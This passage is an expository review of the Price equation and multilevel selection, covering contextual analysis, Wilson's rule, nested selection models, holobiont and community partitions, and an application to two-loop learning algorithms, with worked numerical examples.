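Their simulations suggest that the upper coefficients are hard to estimate. The simulated samples had 15 to 200 top-level units, each containing 5 to 30 middle-level units of 5 to 30 individuals. In samples of up to 10,000 individuals, the typical standard error was about 0.015 for the individual slope, 0.05 for the middle slope and 0.17 for the top one. One of the true top-level slopes was 0.173, about the same size as the typical standard error.

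Small groups also biased the estimates. When Kerkhoff and Nussbeck used the averages of the sampled individuals as the group averages, a true middle slope of 0.289 typically came out as 0.246, and one of −0.058 came out as −0.023. Both errors moved the estimate towards 0.1, the slope at the individual level just below. A second method, which treats the sampled averages as noisy measurements, removed most of this bias but had larger standard errors.

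With only two supergroups, the coefficient of −2 has no statistical support, because a straight line fits any two points. Supergroup B might also live on better soil. Contextual analysis controls for the variables in the regression, but not for unmeasured causes such as soil quality.

### Where contextual analysis misleads

Soft selection is the best-known problem case. Suppose that defectors take more than their share of their group's fixed food supply, so cooperators have 0.4 less fitness than defectors in the same group but all groups do equally well. The equation for an individual is

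w = a − 0.4z + 0.4(group average)

The second coefficient is positive because everyone eats better among cooperators. With the variances of the 16 individuals, contextual analysis gives a group term of +0.03125, even though all groups are equally successful. The Price equation's group term is zero, which most biologists consider the right answer. Thies and Watson report that Goodnight and colleagues disagree and call this group selection, because an individual's fitness depends on its group.

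Contextual analysis also works poorly for genes inside organisms. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, compared it with the Price partition and found that the Price partition carries over to this lower level much better. In an example of his that Thies and Watson discuss, organisms with two copies of gene A produce four gametes, those with one A and one B produce three, two of which carry A, and those with two copies of B produce two. Each copy of A therefore leaves two descendants and each copy of B leaves one, whichever organism it is in. Contextual analysis finds no effect of the organism, even though organisms with two copies of A produce twice as many gametes as those with two copies of B.

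Contextual analysis cannot separate individual and group effects if all members of a group are identical. The individual's trait then equals the group average, so the regression can estimate b₁ + b₂ but neither coefficient alone. Shelton and Michod encountered this problem in models of volvocine algae, whose small colonies grow from single cells. They compare a cell's fitness in its colony with the fitness it would have if it lived alone. This lets them distinguish selection among cells within a colony, selection on how well cells would do alone, and selection on the effects of colony life, all of which can occur at once.

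An individual contributes to its own group's average, so contextual analysis counts the 0.3 that a cooperator among the 16 receives from its own cooperation as a group effect. The *neighbour approach* uses the average of the other members instead. The coefficients for the individual and its neighbours are then −0.1 and +0.9, and the amounts attributed to the individual and group levels shrink from −0.094 and +0.094 to −0.023 and +0.023. The data are the same, and the amounts change only because the neighbour approach counts the cooperator's benefit to itself as an individual effect.

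### Experiments that could decide between the methods

The equation for soft selection is the same as the earlier one, in which each cooperator loses 0.4 in fitness and adds 0.1 to the fitness of every member of its group. Under soft selection individuals compete for a fixed supply of food, while in the earlier case cooperators produce a shared benefit. Each individual's fitness is the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only traits and fitnesses can distinguish them.

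Thies and Watson treat contextual analysis and the Price partition as causal models. Contextual analysis assumes that a trait has an *absolute* effect on its bearer, which is the same in any group. The Price partition assumes a *relative* effect, which depends on how an individual's trait compares with its group's average. Thies and Watson conclude that neither method is correct in general, because the right one is the one whose assumption matches the mechanism.

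Thies and Watson illustrate this with water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds and streams. Aggressive males mate more often than passive males in the same patch, but females leave patches where males harass them. Eldakar and colleagues applied contextual analysis to such patches in 2010, partly because the method was supposed to control for by-products. Thies and Watson suspect that the Price partition fits better, since males probably compete for the females in their own patch.

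To find out, an experimenter could stop females from leaving, which would block the group-wide effect of aggression but leave competition within the patch intact. The result would support contextual analysis if a male's fitness then depended only on his own aggressiveness, and the Price partition if it still depended on the other males. Thies and Watson do not claim that this experiment is practical for every species, and they accept that both models may be wrong.

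Three levels allow more possibilities. The effect of an individual's own trait may be absolute, relative to its supergroup or relative to its group. The effect of a group's average may be absolute or relative to its supergroup. These options give six causal models, and all six produce exactly the fitnesses of the original 16 individuals:

| Effect of own trait | Effect of group average | Individual | Group | Supergroup |
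|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute (contextual analysis) | Absolute | −0.09375 | +0.09375 | −0.03125 |
| Absolute | Relative to supergroup | −0.09375 | +0.075 | −0.0125 |
| Relative to supergroup | Absolute | −0.0875 | +0.09375 | −0.0375 |
| Relative to supergroup | Relative to supergroup | −0.0875 | +0.075 | −0.01875 |
| Relative to group | Absolute | −0.0625 | +0.0625 | −0.03125 |
| Relative to group (Price) | Relative to supergroup | −0.0625 | +0.05 | −0.01875 |

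All six models give the same signs here, but the supergroup figure varies by a factor of three. For the fast and slow runners, the upper levels matter in some models but not in others. To choose among the models, an experimenter would have to block the group-wide and supergroup-wide mechanisms separately.

Okasha and Otsuka reach a similar conclusion from a more general argument. The Price equation describes a change that has already happened, whereas a causal claim also covers what would have happened otherwise. Causal claims therefore require a causal model from outside the equation. They recommend specifying this model first, as a hypothesis that other evidence can refute, and then treating the covariances as estimates of its parameters.

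The choice of model also affects the line between selection and transmission. Okasha and Otsuka imagine a gene that makes its carriers more fertile and also leads them to settle where radiation is high. The radiation kills some carriers and causes mutations in the offspring of others. Settling there then affects both fitness and transmission, so the usual selection and transmission terms no longer represent separate mechanisms.

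In his 2006 book, Okasha judged contextual analysis better on balance, but concluded that "there cannot be a fully general solution". Kaplan agrees that the answer must depend on the biological details, and complains that the book contains too few of them to show how to measure the quantities in a wild population. In *Group selection and contextual analysis*, Earnshaw (2015) thinks that the supposed problem cases for contextual analysis can be resolved, and would keep the Price approach only for offspring-group fitness. But he also finds cases where there is no determinate answer to how much selection was due to groups.

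A Price term therefore does not always measure a cause acting at its level. It is good evidence of such a cause only if we have independent reasons to think that units at that level compete with one another and that lower-level effects do not account for the differences between them.

### Whether levels of selection can be independent

Biologists often say that selection at one level opposes selection at another. Bourrat argues that this makes sense only if selection at one level can change without changing selection at the other, and he asks in what sense that is possible.

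In the strongest sense, he thinks it is impossible, for the same reason that he thinks a group's long-run success cannot diverge from that of its members. A group's properties cannot change unless something about its members does. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*.

Physicists separate the forces on a ball rolling downhill even though those forces are not independent, and a sceptic might cite this as an objection. Bourrat answers that those forces all act on one object at one level. A better comparison would be the friction on the whole ball and the total friction on its atoms, which nobody expects to vary independently.

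He then proposes a weaker requirement. It should be possible to change the strength of selection at the lower level, meaning the slope of relative fitness against trait, and leave the slope at the higher level alone. His test uses two groups of two individuals, with traits 1 and 2 in the first group and 2 and 3 in the second. He lowers the trait of one member of the second group from 2 to 1 without changing anyone's number of offspring, and recalculates the slopes:

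| Method | Lower-level slope | Higher-level slope |
|---|---|---|
| Price partition | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Contextual analysis | 0.25 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.85 |
| Bourrat's alternative | 0.6 → 0.3 | 1 → 1 |

In the first row, each individual's number of offspring initially equals its trait, and the lower-level slope is the slope within the second group. In the second row, the number of offspring initially equals the individual's trait plus its group's average. Both methods fail because changing one member's trait also changes the group average. The neighbour approach also fails, because each individual is someone else's neighbour.

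Bourrat's alternative splits the trait itself into the value an individual would have in isolation and the difference that living in the group makes. Woodlice, for example, use less oxygen in a group than alone. Selection on the first part counts as individual selection, and selection on the second counts as group selection. When Bourrat lowers the isolated part from 1 to 0, the slope for the group part stays the same. With three levels, we could measure individuals alone, then in their group, and then with the group in its supergroup.

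The alternative gives the right answer for the fast and slow runners, provided that they run equally fast alone. But it gives a strange answer for the 16 cooperators and defectors. If a cooperator would still count as a cooperator on its own, the group makes no difference to the trait, and the whole −0.03125 counts as individual selection. The analysis then omits the benefit that cooperators bring to their groups. Bourrat has another version, which splits fitness instead of the trait and could register this benefit, but it fails his own test.

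The test also seems stricter than necessary. It changes one individual's trait but not its fitness, so that individual no longer follows the rule that connects the two. Suppose instead that the rule changes for everyone, so that cooperating reduces the cooperator's own fitness by 0.3 instead of 0.4. In absolute fitness, the contextual coefficient for groups stays at 1.2, while the Price slope among groups rises from 0.8 to 0.9. In this sense, only the contextual coefficients can vary independently. This is the sense that matters for predicting the effect of a change in one mechanism, provided the regression has identified the mechanisms correctly.

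### Wilson's rule

David Sloan Wilson has turned Williams' argument about group adaptations into a rule for any number of levels. As Wilson (2024) states it in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, adaptation at any level of a nested hierarchy requires "a process of selection at that level" and "tends to be undermined by selection at lower levels". Applying the rule means comparing fitnesses among units at each level in turn.

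Breeding experiments on hens provide some of the best evidence, because the breeder chooses the level of selection. In one line, William Muir bred from the most productive hen in each group. These hens were the worst bullies, and after five generations their descendants were so aggressive that egg production collapsed. In another line, he bred from all the hens in the most productive groups, and Wilson reports that production rose by 160% in five generations. Muir selected for egg production in both lines, so the opposite results are hard to explain without the social effects of aggression.

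The first half of the rule is close to a definition. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, describe a group adaptation in Williams' sense as a feature that evolved because it benefits the group. A group adaptation in this sense cannot evolve without selection for group benefit. The rule is still useful as a warning against treating every benefit as an adaptation. For example, beaver dams create habitat for many species, but Wilson would not call this an adaptation of the ecosystem without evidence that ecosystems had been selected for it.

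The fast and slow runners have positive Price terms at all three levels but adaptations only at the lowest, so a positive term at a level is not enough evidence of adaptation there. Applying the rule requires the kind of experiment or causal model that Thies and Watson, and Okasha and Otsuka, call for, because the rule requires selection in the causal sense.

Selection at a level also does not guarantee adaptation at that level. Selection among groups favours cooperation in the 16-individual population, but the share of cooperators falls. Wilson studied mites that travel on burying beetles and depend on them to reach new food. Communities of mites that harm their beetle should send out fewer mites, so selection can act among communities. He found that the mites neither reduced nor increased the beetles' reproductive success.

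Researchers disagree about how strong selection at the higher level must be. Wilson requires only that it outweigh disruptive selection at the lower level. Okasha and Paternotte discuss a stricter account by Gardner and Grafen, who ask when natural selection would make a group behave as if it were trying to maximise its own success. Gardner and Grafen conclude that this would happen mainly in groups of clones, and to a lesser extent in groups whose members cannot compete with one another. Water striders would meet neither standard. Wilson reports that selection within groups favours aggressive males, selection among groups favours passive ones, and the population keeps both.

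The second half of the rule is an empirical generalisation with many exceptions. Some helpful behaviour does not reduce the helper's fitness, so selection within groups does not oppose it. Wilson's example is animals that pool information to make decisions, as African buffalo do in herds of mostly distant relatives.

Even when cooperation is costly, selection against it within groups may not stop it from spreading. Suppose that groups of four form at random, and that each cooperator adds 0.3 to the fitness of every member, including itself, at a cost of 0.2. The slope of fitness on cooperation is −0.2 within groups and +1.0 among them. A quarter of the variance lies among groups, so the overall slope is 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 1.0 = +0.1. Cooperation spreads, although defectors do better in every mixed group. At the original cost of 0.4, the overall slope is −0.1 and cooperation declines.

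Selection at two levels can also favour the same outcome. When groups can settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, selection within each group preserves its pattern and selection among groups favours the patterns that work best. Immune cells multiply at different rates, but Wilson treats this as an exception because the body organises their competition for its own benefit.

With three or more levels, selection may also act in opposite directions at the lower levels. If the negative supergroup coefficient in the 16-individual example reflects a real cause, supergroups do better with fewer cooperators. Selection within groups also favors fewer cooperators, and only selection among groups favors more. The word "tends" allows for such a case, but someone applying the rule mechanically would expect both lower levels to oppose the highest.

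## Models and studies with three or more levels

The nested equation gives the average trait after one generation. Applying it to the next generation requires new selection terms, each a slope multiplied by a variance component, but the equation does not give the new slopes or variance components.

### What the next step needs

For the 16 cooperators and defectors, the slopes of fitness against trait are −0.4 within groups, +0.8 among groups and −1.2 among supergroups. After one generation, the cooperator share falls to 0.348. Even if the rule behind these slopes stays the same, the second generation's result depends on whether the descendants stay in their parents' groups and supergroups or scatter within a large population and form new groups of four and supergroups of eight at random.

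| | Groups stay together | Random regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| Variance among supergroups | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Variance among groups | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| Variance within groups | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Cooperator share one generation later | 0.319 | 0.281 |

Both populations start the second generation with the same average trait, fitness rule and average fitness, but the share of cooperators falls more than twice as far in the population that scatters. Scattering halves the variance among groups, the only level where cooperators gain, and adds variance at the two levels where they lose.

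A model is *dynamically sufficient* if its present state is enough to compute the next state. The average trait alone is not enough here. Adding the three variance components to the state allows one more step, but continuing requires their next values too. A variance is itself an average, of squared distances from the mean, so the Price equation also applies to it. If fitness is linear in the trait, the selection term for the variance contains the average cubed distance from the mean. Computing how that average changes requires fourth powers, and so on without end.

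Modellers stop this chain with an assumption. For example, if the trait always follows a normal distribution, the cubed deviations from the mean average to zero. For a trait that is either 0 or 1, the mean z̄ determines the total variance, z̄(1 − z̄), but not how that variance divides among the levels, which depends on the composition of every group.

Hamilton's model with random groups avoids the problem because scattering resets the shares of variance every generation. Given the fitness rule, the average trait is then enough to calculate the next generation. The missing information comes from the assumption about regrouping, which is not part of the Price equation.

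### Van Veelen's objection

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has criticised the Price equation since 2005. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* summarises the criticism as the claim that the equation is trivial and is useless without further modelling assumptions.

The earlier example of random groups of four illustrates this. A cooperator and a defector can expect the same help from their three neighbours. The cooperator also gets 0.3 from its own cooperation but gives up 0.4, so it is 0.1 worse off and cooperation declines. This calculation needs no covariances. The two-level equation gives the same answer in more steps, by adding −0.3 from within groups to +0.2 from among them.

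Nowak and Highfield made a similar complaint in 2011, calling the equation a mere tautology. *The Mathematics of Evolution* reports that Frank sees this as a strength, because one can split a complicated change into parts, analyze each part with whatever model suits it, and add the results without leaving anything out. Gardner instead defends the equation as a definition of selection.

*The Mathematics of Evolution* takes Frank's side but concedes that the framework cannot give biological insight without models or data, so the two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. They still disagree about whether rewriting a model's result as covariances is worth the trouble. For the random groups, it shows where cooperators win and lose, but it doesn't help anyone predict. It would be more useful if it led to a result about a model that would be hard to find by direct counting.

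### A model with any number of levels

Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues come close to providing one in *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* (2024). They wanted a model they could simulate, so they rejected the recursive Price equation, which is not, in general, dynamically sufficient.

The model extends the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model of a population of fixed size. Each member of the new generation is a copy of a member of the old one, and fitter members are more likely to be copied. In the multilevel version, N individuals make a group, N groups make a supergroup, and so on for any number of levels. The levels are numbered upwards from 0, the level of individuals.

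At each step, the model draws one level at random, with probability pₗ for level l, and only the units at that level reproduce. If that level is groups, each supergroup fills its N places with copies of its own groups, including their members. Groups compete only with groups in the same supergroup, and no unit changes size.

A unit's fitness is the sum of its members' fitnesses plus a bonus:

fₗ = κψ + Σ fₗ₋₁

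Here ψ is the average similarity between pairs of members, which is 1 if they are all identical. When the members are themselves groups, the model compares them using the Wasserstein distance, the least change needed to turn one group's composition into the other's. Warrell and colleagues call κ the *cooperativity strength*. The name may mislead, because κ only sets how strongly selection favors units whose members are alike, and no unit in the model gives up fitness to help another.

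Without mutation, the expected change in the average of any individual trait φ is

**E[Δφ̄] = Σₗ pₗ Cov(φ, Ωₗ)**

where Ωₗ is the expected number of copies of the level-l unit that an individual belongs to. The proof is short. A group that reproduces copies each member exactly, so a member can expect as many copies as its group. Given the level drawn, the ordinary Price equation with perfect copying then yields one covariance, and averaging over the draw yields the sum. Warrell and colleagues describe the result as a special case of Sean Rice's stochastic Price equation, which deals in expected changes instead of realised ones.

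Each covariance is taken over the whole population but measures selection at only one level. Ωₗ is the same for every individual in a level-l unit, so differences below that level contribute nothing. It also averages 1 within every unit one level up, so differences above level l contribute nothing either. The formula is therefore a nested expansion with soft selection at every level, in which pₗ measures how often selection acts at level l, much as s does in Frank's model of groups that compete less often than individuals.

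Take eight individuals in four pairs, with the pairs in two sets of two. One individual has a fitness of 0.8 and the other seven have 0.4. The two types are as different as the model allows, and each of the three levels is equally likely to reproduce. The table gives the expected change in the share of the fitter type, which starts at 0.125:

| Level that reproduces | κ = 0 | κ = 4 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
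| Individuals | +0.042 | +0.042 | +0.042 |
| Pairs | +0.025 | −0.025 | −0.034 |
| Sets of two pairs | +0.014 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| Average over the draw | +0.027 | +0.001 | −0.003 |

When κ = 0, the fitter individual also raises the fitness of its pair and its set, so selection favours it at all three levels. A positive κ lowers the fitness of the one mixed pair relative to uniform pairs. At κ = 4, the mixed pair has a fitness of 1.2 + 2 = 3.2, while the uniform pair beside it, whose members are both the less fit type, has a fitness of 0.8 + 4 = 4.8.

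Warrell and colleagues prove that the pattern in the first column holds for every state of the population. When κ is 0, the expected average fitness never falls at any level, so in this sense the levels do not conflict. A unit's fitness is then the sum of the fitnesses of the individuals in it, which makes the averages at different levels proportional to one another. When the trait in the equation is fitness itself, each covariance becomes a variance divided by an average, which cannot be negative.

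They also prove that conflict becomes possible once κ is large enough. If at least two genotypes differ in fitness, N is even and all levels are equally likely to reproduce, then above some threshold κ*, every level except the highest reproducing one has some state in which its average fitness is expected to fall. They construct such a state by filling half of one unit with the fitter genotype and giving all other individuals the less fit one. Reproduction at higher levels then tends to remove the mixed unit, and the fitter genotype with it. In the population of eight, the average fitness of individuals is expected to fall in some state once κ passes about 5.

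The theorem concerns whether such states exist, not how often a population would visit them. A population of identical individuals has no conflict at any κ.

At the highest level that reproduces, the average fitness of groups is never expected to fall when there are two genotypes in two groups of two, however large κ is, but in larger groups it can be. For example, if every group contains exactly one individual of the fitter type, selection among individuals makes that type more common, which leaves the groups more mixed on average. When κ is large, this loss of similarity lowers the groups' average fitness. Warrell and colleagues used a computer search to find cases of this kind for every group size above five that they tried.

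This partly answers van Veelen. The absence of conflict at κ = 0 holds for any number of levels and any state, and the covariance form keeps the proof to a few lines. But Warrell and colleagues derived the result only after specifying who competes with whom and what makes a unit fit, as van Veelen would insist. The result also covers only one expected step at a time. To study longer histories, they ran simulations on a travelling-salesman problem, and in some runs fitness rose at the lower levels while it fell at the top.

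*Evolution of the connectivity and indispensability of a transferable gene* (2022) combines the two tools in the same way for genes that microbes pass to one another. Its Price equation has two levels and spans billions of microbial generations in a single step. One part describes the births and deaths of whole populations of the gene, and the other describes change within each population of hosts. The equation leaves out chance, so the study adds computer simulations to find out how far random events would shift the gene from its expected course.

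### Hosts, microbes and the sets they form

In August 2026 Carvajal-Rodríguez extended his model of the *holobiont*, a host together with its microbes, to three nested levels. He measures change with the Jeffreys divergence and asks whether selection favours particular combinations beyond any selection on their individual components.

Consider mated pairs of octopuses, where each animal has a size, a type of skin microbe and a type of gut microbe. Associations can arise at three levels:

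- Large females may be paired with large males more often than chance would have it.
- Among pairs with the same two sizes, the female's microbes may go with particular microbes in the male.
- Inside one animal, a type of skin microbe may go with a type of gut microbe.

At each level, the model compares the observed frequency of a combination with the frequency expected if its parts had combined independently. The expected frequency is based on the frequencies of the parts after selection, so if large animals simply become more common, the first kind of association stays at zero.

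The contributions of the levels do not add up quite as simply as Price terms do. Suppose two combinations of sizes are equally common and one rises to 60%. Within that combination, a microbial type rises from 50% to 75%, while nothing changes within the other. The total divergence is 0.191. The change in sizes contributes 0.041, and the change in microbes contributes 0.151 when each combination is weighted by the average of its old and new frequencies. The remaining −0.001 is a coupling term, needed because the sizes and microbes changed together.

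A divergence multiplied by the number of observations roughly follows a chi-squared distribution if sampling error is the only source of the divergence. With three sizes and two animals per pair, the test of association between the sizes of mates has 3² − 1 − 2 × 2 = 4 degrees of freedom. Each pair is one observation, so 200 animals give 100 observations.

Carvajal-Rodríguez tried his tests on 1,080 invented octopuses. There are three sizes and two types each of skin and gut microbe, and random combination would put 90 animals in every cell of this table:

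| Size | Skin A, gut A | Skin A, gut B | Skin B, gut A | Skin B, gut B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 160 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Medium | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Large | 40 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Each size still accounts for a third of the animals and each microbial type for half. The divergence is 0.154, and multiplying by 1,080 gives 166. With 11 degrees of freedom, chance alone would give about 11. The departure comes entirely from the associations, since small octopuses tend to carry type A and large ones type B.

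These octopuses do not live in pairs or any other higher-level set, so the example does not test the two upper kinds of association. Enough real data to test them would be hard to collect, because an octopus in this scheme has 12 possible states and a mated pair has 144. The number of observations that gave 90 expected animals per cell would give 7.5 expected pairs per cell. Carvajal-Rodríguez advises merging categories or simulating the null distribution when cells are sparse.

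He acknowledges other limits. Random drift between the two time points makes the tests reject the null hypothesis too often. Animals may share microbes only because they share a tank, so the expected frequencies have to be calculated from the pool available to each animal. If microbes affect how large an octopus grows, the table could arise without any selection for the combination. The model also does not separate the assembly of a holobiont from its later survival, so a real preference could have acted at either stage.

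### Levels made by ancestry

The levels in a nested expansion can be families whose members do not live together. *The Mathematics of Evolution* proves a theorem about *composed processes*, in which one process of selection and transmission follows another. Founders produce children in the first process, and those children produce grandchildren in the second. Each child belongs to exactly one founder's family, so families can serve as the higher level when we analyse the second process.

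Suppose one founder has trait 1 and the other has trait 0. The first has three children, with traits 1, 1 and 0, and the second has one child, with trait 0. The two children with trait 1 then have three offspring each, their sibling has four and their cousin has none. Each of these offspring has the same trait as its parent. The average trait is 0.5 among the founders, 0.5 among their children and 0.6 among their grandchildren.

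| Source of change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Selection among founders | +0.25 |
| Transmission from founders to children | −0.25 |
| Selection among families | +0.167 |
| Selection among children within families | −0.067 |
| Total | +0.10 |

The theorem guarantees that such a split exists for any two successive processes, including continuous ones, even if their effects on the trait are not additive. A third process would add another level in the same way.

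The table compares ordinary family averages, as the nested expansion does. The theorem instead multiplies each family's averages by the family's relative size before comparing them. With this weighting, the two family terms become +0.5 and −0.4. The total is the same, but selection among families appears three times as strong.

### Splitting a community's response

Collins and Gardner (2009), in *Integrating physiological, ecological and evolutionary change*, used the Price equation to split a whole community's response to environmental change into three parts that add up to the total. The physiological part is any response by individuals that involves no genetic change. The evolutionary part comes from some genotypes outgrowing others within a species, and the ecological part comes from some species outgrowing others. Biologists usually study the three separately, partly because they can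 run at different speeds.

Collins and Gardner worked through two examples, the rise of toxin resistance in microbial communities and carbon uptake by marine phytoplankton when carbon dioxide is high. They report that the method let them rule out some proposed mechanisms for the change in a community and identify where the necessary data did not exist.

Only two of the partition's three parts are selection terms, one for species and one for genotypes within species. The physiological part is the remaining transmission term. A third selection term would need another level, such as several communities that compete with one another.

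The form of the equation also matters. In *Competition limits adaptation and productivity in a photosynthetic alga at elevated CO2*, Collins (2010) applied the alternative form of the Price equation, which uses Cov(w, z′), to experimental data, measuring the selection terms with trait values from after the environmental change.

An invented example shows the difference this can make. Two equally common species each consist of two equally common clones, and mean fitness is 1.

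| Clone | Carbon uptake in air | Uptake at high CO₂ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species P, first clone | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Species P, second clone | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Species Q, first clone | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Species Q, second clone | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |

The community's average uptake rises from 1.5 to 2.8, and the two forms explain the rise differently:

| Source of change | Values after the change | Values before the change |
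|---|---|---|
| Among species (ecology) | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Among clones within species (evolution) | +0.2 | 0 |
| Within clones (physiology) | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Total | +1.3 | +1.3 |

Species P replaces part of species Q. The standard form counts this as a loss because P takes up less carbon than Q in air, while the alternative form counts it as a gain because P takes up more at high carbon dioxide. The alternative form gives the more sensible answer for a biologist asking how competition affects carbon uptake in the new environment. It is also practical here because biologists can measure a clone's response to carbon dioxide before any clone has died out, which removes the usual difficulty of assigning a Δz to units without descendants.

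### An experiment with algae

Collins grew three strains of the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* for about 320 generations. One was a wild type, one fixed carbon slowly, and one had a defect in the machinery that concentrates carbon inside the cell. She grew each strain alone, the two mutants together, and all three together. Each community had three replicates in air, in 1% carbon dioxide, and in carbon dioxide that rose to 1% in 20 steps. Every strain started from a single clone, so any evolution within it had to come from new mutations.

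In well-mixed flasks, one strain would have eliminated the others before they had time to evolve. Collins therefore used plates with 96 small wells, which slowed competition to about the pace of adaptation. The trait was absorbance, the amount of light a culture blocks, which rises with the number of cells.

For the wild type alone, absorbance rose by 0.74. Physiology contributed 0.18 and evolution within the strain contributed 0.56. The ecological term was zero because there was only one strain.

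In the mixed communities, one strain had taken over almost completely by the end, and the same strain won all three replicates of each treatment. Competition had removed the strains that would have become the most productive on their own. After evolving alone at constant high carbon dioxide, the wild type reached a maximum absorbance of 0.97 and the slow fixer 1.08, while the strain with the carbon-concentrating defect reached only 0.30. Yet that strain won both mixed competitions at high carbon dioxide, and the communities it took over reached 0.47 and 0.38.

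Collins also could not predict the winners from how well the ancestors grew at high carbon dioxide or how strongly they responded to it. The test had little statistical power because there were so few strains, but the result is a reason for caution about forecasting communities from measurements of single species.

Overall, strains that had adapted among competitors ended up less fit and less productive than strains that had adapted alone. The ecological and evolutionary terms add up exactly to the total change, but one process altered the other. An evolutionary term measured in a single-strain culture therefore poorly predicts the same term in a community.

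### Other measured partitions

*Eco-evolutionary partitioning metrics* (Govaert, 2018) reviews the main methods for separating ecological from evolutionary change, some of which use the Price equation. Govaert and colleagues published one of these Price equation methods in 2016, for populations that reproduce asexually. It splits the change in a trait into shifts in the abundance of genetic lineages and change within each lineage. The two trait measurements can be many generations apart because the method tracks lineages and does not need to match parents with offspring.

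A study of Soay sheep on St Kilda combined an age-structured version of the Price equation with a detailed model of survival, growth and reproduction, and found that most of the change in the sheep's body mass was ecological. The equation can legitimately be applied to age classes, but they are not groups whose members live together and compete with other groups.

In one of the best-known results in the field, changes in beak shape and body size affected the growth of a population of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos 2.2 times as much as changes in the seed supply did. That figure comes from an analysis of variance in the growth rate rather than from the Price equation. The analysis doesn't include a covariance between fitness and trait, so the figure is not a selection term.

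Few studies cover whole communities. Hattich (2021), in *Experimentally decomposing phytoplankton community change into ecological and evolutionary contributions*, attributes this scarcity to the data required. A Price partition needs the frequency and trait value of each genotype within every species. Godsoe (2025) looks beyond single communities and divides changes in biodiversity into contributions from selection at several spatial scales, both among habitats and within communities.

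Mitochondria inside cells inside organisms would be an obvious case for three selection terms, since shortened mitochondrial genomes can spread within a cell while harming it. A researcher would need to measure the share of shortened genomes in each cell, the number of descendants of each cell and the number of offspring of each organism, all over the same interval. This is difficult because cells and organisms reproduce at very different speeds, and counting a cell's genomes usually requires destroying the cell.

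### How common such studies are

Marín (2026), in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, gives the widest count of the evidence. The review began with 2,950 articles and ended with 280 empirical studies that support selection at more than one level. Of these, 180 are experiments and 100 are from natural populations, and 199 have appeared since 2012. The review counts a study as support if it explicitly measured selection at different levels, even if selection among individuals was stronger.

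| Main level studied | Studies |
|---|---|
| Local populations or other groups of organisms | 198 |
| Colonies, mostly of social insects | 31 |
| Aggregates of microbes such as yeast or amoebas | 24 |
| Communities of several species | 13 |
| Cells | 4 |
| Genetic elements | 3 |
| Clones or modules of algae and seagrass | 3 |
| Nuclei in fungi | 2 |
| Species | 2 |

The top three rows, which cover organisms in various kinds of groups, make up 90.4% of the total. The other 9.6% involve other levels, but this is not the share of studies with three levels, because the review classifies each study by the level it mainly examined. For example, a study of nuclei in a fungus may compare only nuclei and spores.

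Even where biologists have measured multilevel selection most carefully, they have usually stopped at two levels. Marín extracted regression coefficients from 26 studies that measured the strength of selection at each level. These studies used contextual analysis to compare selection on individual organisms with selection on their groups.

The search may have missed relevant work. It excluded journals in medicine, mathematics and computer science, and medical journals probably contain many studies of tumours and mitochondrial disease. Its search terms also included "multilevel selection" and "group selection", which ecologists who partition a community's response to carbon dioxide have little reason to use.

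## Selection at several levels in learning algorithms and populations of AI agents

The designer of a simulated population chooses its levels of selection in advance, along with which members compete and what a copy inherits, whereas biologists have to find out which levels a natural population has. The program can also log every act of copying, providing the ancestry records that field studies usually lack.

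### Learning with an inner and an outer loop

Many learning algorithms have two loops. A fast inner loop trains a model for some number of steps, and a slow outer loop uses the results to choose the starting point for the next round. Frank analyses these methods in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, beginning with a law for one level:

**Δz̄ = Mf + b + ξ**

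Here the trait z is a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does. Fitness is performance relative to the population average, so w̄ = 1. M is the variance of the parameter and f is the slope of fitness against it, so Mf is the selection term. The transmission term is b, and ξ is random noise. With many parameters, M becomes a matrix of variances and covariances, and f becomes a list of slopes.

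Frank also applies the law to ordinary training, where there is one model and no population. Gradient descent moves a parameter by the slope of performance times a step size. If the slope is 3 and the step size is 0.1, the parameter moves by 0.3, the same amount as the average of a population with a fitness slope of 3 and a variance of 0.1. Frank argues that the update depends only on M, f and b, whether they come from a real population or from a programmer's choice.

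For two levels, he applies the nested expansion and gets

**Δz̄ = M_B f_B + b_B + E(M_g f_g + b_g)**

The subscript B marks comparisons between groups, and the subscript g marks quantities within group g. The two products represent selection among groups and selection within them, and the b terms split the bias into a part common to all groups and the remainder.

How we read an algorithm in these terms depends on what its outer loop passes on. In some methods, the next round inherits only the starting parameters, not the results of training. Frank's example is a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan, in which a string of 20 bits has to match a single target and all other strings perform equally badly. Only about one random string in a million matches, so selection has almost no differences in fitness to act on. But if each string can mutate at random for several rounds during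 its lifetime, and does well if it ever hits the target, strings that start closer to the target succeed more often. Fitness then rises gradually as the starting string gets closer to the target, even though offspring inherit only the original string.

Other methods pass on the trained parameters. The outer loop may, for instance, copy a strong learner over a weak one. An invented example with four learners and one parameter shows the difference:

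| Learner | Before training | After training | Copies in next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Fourth | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The average starts at 4. The selection term is +0.75 whether copies inherit the trained values or only the starting values, because the learner with the lowest starting value disappears. If copies inherit the trained values, the transmission term is +2.25, which is the effect of training weighted by the number of copies, and the next round starts at an average of 7. If they inherit only the starting values, the transmission term is zero and the next round starts at 4.75.

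In the first case, copying raises the average from 6 to 7, but 0.25 of that increase comes from the interaction between fitness and training, since the fourth learner improved most and also got the extra copy. The standard equation counts this 0.25 as transmission, and the alternative form counts it as selection.

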